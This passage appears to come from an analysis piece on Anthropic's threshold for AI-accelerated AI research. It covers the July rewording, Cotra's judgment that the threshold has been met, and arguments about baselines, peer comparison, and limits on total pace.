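By then, Anthropic had reworded the threshold. As summarised by Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, the July version requires that Anthropic observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and that the automation of AI research be a plausible cause. In early November, Anthropic said in a filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, but Cotra judged on November 6 that Anthropic had already met it.

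Neither condition refers to rivals. If AI assistants doubled the pace of research at every leading lab, adjusting for peers' progress would hide the feedback loop that the threshold is meant to detect.

Anthropic makes a different adjustment, based on the cause of the acceleration. In April, it explained that more staff or computing power could trigger a threshold based only on a lab's total pace, when the concern is AI speeding up its own development. Comparing a lab with its peers is a poor substitute for investigating the cause. If every lab accelerates at once, they may share a method such as reasoning, but they may also all be using AI to do research.

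There is also a case for a separate limit on total speed, whatever the cause. A lab that doubles its pace by buying more chips will reach dangerous capabilities as soon as one that doubles it with AI assistants, leaving the same amount of time to prepare safeguards. The feedback loop adds to the danger because it could increase the pace further.

The baseline for either kind of limit must stay fixed. If a lab goes from gaining 15 points a year to 30 and stays at 30, its ratio to the previous year's rate is 2 at first and 1 a year later, although it is still improving twice as fast as it did originally. The July wording avoids this problem by always comparing progress with the period before AI contributed much.
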